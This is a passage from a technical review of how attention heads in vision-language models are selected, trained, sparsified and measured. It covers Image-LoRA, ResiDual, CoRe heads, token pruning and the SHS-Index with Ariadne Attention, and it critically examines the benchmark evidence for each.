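The ScreenSpot-Pro test has 581 examples, so Image-LoRA's 0.17-point lead in the first row amounts to one example. On the smallest screenshots, ordinary LoRA got 13 more examples right. The 72-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, with Image-LoRA slightly ahead on the largest screenshots and four points behind on the smallest.

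The saving in computation hardly matters in practice, because the counts leave out the frozen model, which accounts for nearly all the computation. A model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 14 billion operations per token, so one forward pass over the 5,000 or so tokens in the first row takes about 70 trillion. Image-LoRA saves 61 billion, less than 0.1% of that. It also adds a small overhead in use, because it applies only to image tokens and so has to stay separate from the original matrices. Ordinary LoRA can be merged into them after training.

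A more useful benefit of Image-LoRA is that the model behaves exactly as before when there is no picture, because the method adapts only image tokens. This is true whichever heads it trains. After training on screenshots, the Image-LoRA model still solved 25.55% of the maths problems in GSM8K, a text-only test, while the ordinary LoRA model fell to 24.79%, a difference of ten problems out of 1,319.

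### Do the trained heads need a visual role?

Luo and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing the 28 value heads. One baseline took the heads whose attention best matched the target region, much like the scores for localization and visual retrieval heads. These are the accuracies on ScreenSpot-Pro, by number of image tokens:

| Value heads trained | 4,195 | 3,367 | 2,534 | 1,677 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
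| 28, by gradient and diversity | 37.35% | 30.98% | 24.44% | 18.24% |
| 28, by gradient only | 35.11% | 28.40% | 23.75% | 17.9% |
| 28 at random | 34.42% | 28.40% | 21.86% | 16.87% |
| 28, by attention to the target region | 32.87% | 25.99% | 20.14% | 16.18% |
| All 112 | 35.11% | 28.57% | 25.82% | 19.28% |

At every size, training the heads that already attend to the right place worked worse than training random ones. This may be because these heads already do their job well, so changing them gains little, or because they are similar to one another. The diversity step helped, since choosing by gradient alone was only slightly better than choosing at random.

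The gap between the full selection rule and random heads is 1.4 to 2.9 points, or 8 to 17 examples. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary across random sets of heads. It also compares settings of the selection rule on the same 581 examples used for the main results, so the chosen settings may be partly overfitted to those examples. The ranking is suggestive, but it would need several random sets and a test on new examples to be convincing.

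### Reweighting the directions inside a head

Image-LoRA can make a head produce new outputs, whereas ResiDual only strengthens or weakens what an image encoder's heads already produce. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) observe in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* that a CLIP-style encoder adds up the outputs of all its heads, including many that are irrelevant to a given task. They found heads, or groups of heads, whose outputs matched the class descriptions better than the encoder's full output did.

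The method runs images through the encoder and applies PCA to each head's outputs, which gives a set of directions $p_1, p_2, \dots$ ordered by how much the outputs vary along them. It then learns one weight $\lambda_i$ for each direction. For a head with output $u$ and average output $\mu$, the reweighting has this form:

$$\tilde u = \mu + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(p_i\cdot(u-\mu)\big)\,p_i$$

Suppose a head's outputs vary along two directions, one separating red objects from blue ones and the other separating striped objects from plain ones. If the task is to name colours, training might set the weights on these directions to 2 and 0. This would double the colour component of the head's output and remove the stripe component.

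ResiDual can scale each head's contribution separately, even if one head encodes the digit and another encodes the background along the same direction. The alternative, training a single linear transformation of the encoder's final output, can't separate these contributions because they have already been added together, so any transformation of the sum scales both equally.

Basile and colleagues tested ResiDual with seven encoders on ten datasets and reported accuracy comparable to full fine-tuning. ResiDual trained up to 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and up to 100 times fewer than a linear transformation of the output.

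These results suggest that the heads' outputs already contain much of what a new task needs. However, the results don't depend on knowing what each head does, because training sets the weights. PCA may also describe some heads poorly. The first direction explains about half of a head's variance in the encoders' early layers but only about 10% in late layers, where the outputs lie on more curved surfaces that straight directions can't capture well.

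### Full attention for only a few heads

Full attention takes a lot of computation for long inputs because every token attends to every earlier one, so doubling a video's length roughly quadruples the work. If only a few heads need to search the whole input, the others could attend only to nearby tokens.

In *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used this idea to speed up VLMs. They scored each head by the share of attention it sends from the question's tokens to the image tokens that contain the answer, and called the top scorers Context-aware Retrieval (CoRe) heads. Their score closely resembles the version that picked out the most necessary heads in Kadir and Sonntag's tests.

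They calculated the score on photographs, videos and two collections of long documents. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the head rankings from different datasets correlated at 0.79 to 0.92, and about 30 of the roughly 58 heads in the top 5% were the same for all four datasets. High scores were less concentrated in InternVL3.5, where they were spread over nearly the whole network.

To test whether the models need these heads, Sun and colleagues set the heads' attention scores to zero before softmax. Each disabled head then attends equally to the whole input and outputs an average of it, rather than selecting parts. On MMLongBench, a long-document test, disabling five heads lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy from about 45.3% to 27.0% and LLaVA-OneVision's from 16.4% to 10.6%. With 30 heads disabled, both scored below 7%. Disabling the lowest-ranked heads did less damage than disabling random ones.

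The paper doesn't say whether the random heads were matched to the CoRe heads by layer, although the CoRe heads are mostly in the middle layers. The intervention itself may also be flawed. The published pseudocode blocks attention to later tokens and then overwrites all of a head's scores with zeros, which would remove the block. If the real code does the same, the disabled heads also mix in information from later in the prompt, which they never did in training.

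### How much faster do the models run?

Sun and colleagues kept full attention for the top CoRe heads and restricted every other head to nearby tokens and a few tokens at the start of the input. They did this only during prefill, the stage in which the model processes the prompt before it writes anything. These are some of the results on MLVU, a test of questions about long videos:

| Model | Heads with full attention | Average score | Prefill speed |
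|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 100% | 64.7 | 1.0× |
| | 19.1% | 64.8 | 1.8× |
| | 2.6% | 61.0 | 2.1× |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 65.8 | 1.0× |
| | 21.7% | 65.9 | 1.8× |
| | 8.7% | 65.6 | 2.1× |
| | 1.7% | 62.8 | 2.3× |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 69.4 | 1.0× |
| | 4.9% | 68.7 | 2.1× |
| | 1.2% | 67.6 | 2.2× |

Reducing the share of heads from 21.7% to 1.7% in Qwen3-VL-8B lowers the score by three points and adds little speed. The figures are consistent with attention originally taking about 60% of the prefill time. Removing nearly all of that leaves the other 40%, mostly the feed-forward layers, so the speedup can't rise much above 2.5×. The speedup grows with input length because attention takes a larger share of the time on longer inputs.

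Averages also hide some losses. With 1.2% of heads at full attention, Qwen3-VL-32B's score for counting actions fell from 38.8 to 33.5. In Sun and colleagues' table, restricting the heads improved scores in only 5 of 34 cases for questions about the order and number of actions, although they say it often improved these answers, perhaps by filtering out noise.

The table also has no row in which random heads keep full attention, so we can't tell how much of the result depends on choosing CoRe heads. The choice probably matters a lot at 1.7%, but a random selection might work nearly as well at around 20%.

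This method doesn't save memory for stored keys and values, because the model returns to full attention in all heads while it writes the answer and so needs the keys and values of every token. Discarding image tokens does save this memory, and some methods use differences between heads to decide which tokens to keep. *HAP* (2026) weights some heads more than others when it ranks the image tokens. Keeping 64 of 576 tokens reduced the stored keys and values to 25% and the running time from 0.48 to 0.19 seconds, with 99.7% of the original performance. HAP's ranking stayed reliable across layers, whereas weighting all heads equally failed in early layers, where some heads attend to sinks or spread their attention widely.

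*Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026) likewise reports that only a small fraction of heads can pinpoint the important image tokens. Its method also discards 88.9% of the tokens, but LLaVA-1.5-7B keeps 95.9% of its performance and runs 1.62 times as fast. The two sets of figures may come from different tests and hardware, so they don't show which method is better.

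### Separating objects from background

Image encoders also need a lot of computation, since a high-resolution picture produces thousands of tokens. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder reduces this by dividing the picture into chunks and, in most layers, letting each token attend only to tokens in its own chunk. Qwen3-VL went back to full attention. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what is lost by chunking.

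Two encoders were trained under identical conditions, except that one used full attention and the other used chunked attention. With full attention, some heads favoured foreground objects and others favoured the background. With chunked attention, the heads looked more alike, and their attention maps showed the edges of the chunks.

The SHS-Index (for Semantic Head Specialization) puts a number on this difference. For each head, add up the attention that a token $j$ receives from all the tokens that can attend to it:

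$$r_h(j) = \sum_i a^{h}_{ij}$$

Then compute the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen foreground token receives more attention than a randomly chosen background token, counting ties as half. Suppose two foreground tokens receive 0.9 and 0.4, and three background tokens receive 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The first foreground token beats all three background tokens and the second beats two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A head that favours the background by the same margin has an AUROC of 0.17. Both are equally specialised, so the head's score is

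$$\mathrm{SHS}_h = \max(\mathrm{AUROC}_h,\; 1-\mathrm{AUROC}_h)$$

The index is the average of this score over all images, layers and heads. It was 0.606 for full attention and 0.577 for chunks, on a scale from 0.5 to 1.

Because the formula takes the larger value separately for each image, the index can count some heads that have nothing to do with objects. For example, a head that always attends to the left half of the image might have an AUROC of 0.8 when the object is on the left and 0.2 when it is on the right, and it would score 0.8 both times. He and colleagues report that heads kept the same preference across the images they analysed, which makes this less of a concern. Fixing each head's preferred side on one set of images and measuring it on another would settle the question.

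They also calculated the index for 16 published encoders and VLMs. The 11 with full attention scored .610 to .648, and the five with chunked attention scored .584 to .586. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems because four of the five are different sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and share an encoder design, and the fifth has an encoder with the same dimensions.

### Eight designs and a correlation of .858

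He and colleagues then trained more encoders to find out which features of full attention matter. Replacing the chunks with a sliding window, which gives neighbouring tokens overlapping views, raised the index from .577 to .588. Putting the tokens in row order, so that neighbours in the sequence are usually neighbours in the picture, raised it to .600.

They also tried a sink, a learned number $b_h$ for each head that absorbs attention the head has no use for. If $z_{ij}$ is the score before softmax, the weight becomes

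$$a^h_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{j'} e^{z_{ij'}}}$$

The weights can now sum to less than one. For example, if a head attends to two tokens with $e^{z}=1$ each, and $e^{b_h}=2$, each token gets a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

This table shows the average scores of all nine encoders on 20 image tests after 8,000 training steps. Each encoder uses full attention in four of its 32 layers, and the first column describes the other 28.

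| Attention pattern | SHS-Index | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks | .577 | 37.35 |
| Chunks, sink | .579 | 37.94 |
| Sliding window, block order | .588 | 38.09 |
| Sliding window, block order, sink | .597 | 39.13 |
| Sliding window, row order | .600 | 38.80 |
| Sliding window, row order, sink | .598 | 40.14 |
| Ariadne Attention | .602 | 40.40 |
| Full attention | .606 | 40.92 |
| Full attention, sink | .611 | 39.95 |

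The index correlated with the average over 22 tests (these 20 and two video tests) at $r = .858$ (95% interval .51 to .98). This correlation is based on only eight designs, each trained once, and excludes Ariadne Attention, which the researchers designed later. After 10,000 steps the correlation was .66 (p = .077), though those scores include one test that the researchers had not yet corrected. The training took about 100,000 GPU-hours, so repeating it with several random seeds would take a lot of compute.

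### Why the correlation doesn't show that specialisation helps

The eight designs differ in more than specialisation. Full attention lets a token use information from anywhere in the picture, which could both improve the encoder and help heads tell objects from background. The average distance over which tokens attend has a rank correlation of .833 with the scores, nearly as high as the SHS-Index's .857. But doubling the sliding window in Ariadne Attention lowered both the index and the scores, so a wider view isn't always better.

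The sink gives more direct evidence against a simple causal link. In the row-order design, adding it lowered the index slightly, from .600 to .598, but raised the average score from 38.80 to 40.14. With full attention, adding it raised the index to its highest value, .611, but lowered the score by almost a point. He and colleagues suggest that the sink pushed too many heads towards the foreground in that case. If so, a good encoder needs a balance of roles, which an average of head scores can't measure.

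The index can also fall as a model improves during training. Between 2,000 and 8,000 steps, the full-attention encoder's index fell from .627 to .606 while its average score rose from 21.48 to 40.92. The paper says the index is neither a causal measure nor a way to predict progress within one training run.

Removing heads didn't show that specialised ones matter more, either. He and colleagues removed heads from the full-attention encoder by replacing their values with averages. Removing the eight heads they describe as most specialised lowered the average score by 1.25 points, and removing the eight least specialised lowered it by 1.07. But they ranked heads by AUROC, so the bottom eight may include heads that specialise in the background, and the test may not compare specialised heads with unspecialised ones.

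Removing all 16 together did much more damage, for instance lowering the score on OCRBench, a reading test, by 16.7 points. The researchers conclude that specialisation works collectively. But 16 is also the number of heads in each layer, so the experiment may have switched off all attention in the affected layers, which would hurt any encoder.

A causal test would keep the attention pattern fixed and change only the specialisation. For example, researchers could train two copies of the same encoder, adding a loss term that encourages heads to separate foreground from background in one copy and discourages this in the other. If the first copy performed better across several random seeds, specialisation would be the likely cause.

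### Ariadne Attention

Ariadne Attention combines the features that He and colleagues had tested. In each group of eight layers, four use sliding windows in row order, three use sliding windows in column order and one uses full attention. Information can therefore spread along the rows in some layers and along the columns in others. The sliding-window layers also have sinks.

Ariadne Attention averaged 40.40 on the 20 image tests, compared with 40.92 for full attention and 37.35 for chunks, and used 6.5 times fewer attention operations than full attention. The column layers added only 0.26 points, since the row-order design with a sink had already reached 40.14. The index alone wouldn't have led to that design, because designs without the sink score better on it.

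The saving in time is smaller than the saving in operations. For an image of 896 × 896 pixels, the encoder's running time fell by 13.5%, from 123.5 to 106.8 milliseconds. Attention took about a fifth of the original time, so removing it completely couldn't have saved more than that. At 1,792 × 1,792 pixels, where attention makes up much more of the work, the saving was 39.4%.

The averages are close, but scores on some individual tests differ a lot. On V*, which involves finding small details in large pictures, Ariadne Attention scored 39.8, compared with 28.8 for chunks and 48.7 for full attention. On the one counting test, it scored 20.4, below both chunks (22.3) and full attention (25.1). The researchers paired every encoder with a small language model (half a billion parameters) so that the language model couldn't compensate for a weak encoder. The differences might shrink with the larger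 language models that people use in practice.
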